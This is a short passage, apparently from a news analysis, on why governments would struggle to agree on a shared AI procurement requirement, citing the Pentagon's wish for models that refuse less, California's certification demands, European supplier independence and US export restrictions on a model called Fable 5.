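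Agreeing on the requirement would be the hard part. The Pentagon, the biggest buyer, wants models that refuse fewer requests, while California's governor has asked officials for certifications on harmful bias and civil rights. European governments that are leaving Microsoft to gain independence may not want to commit to American AI suppliers, even on good terms. A group without the United States would also depend on companies that Washington can bar at short notice from serving foreigners, as it did with Fable 5 in June.
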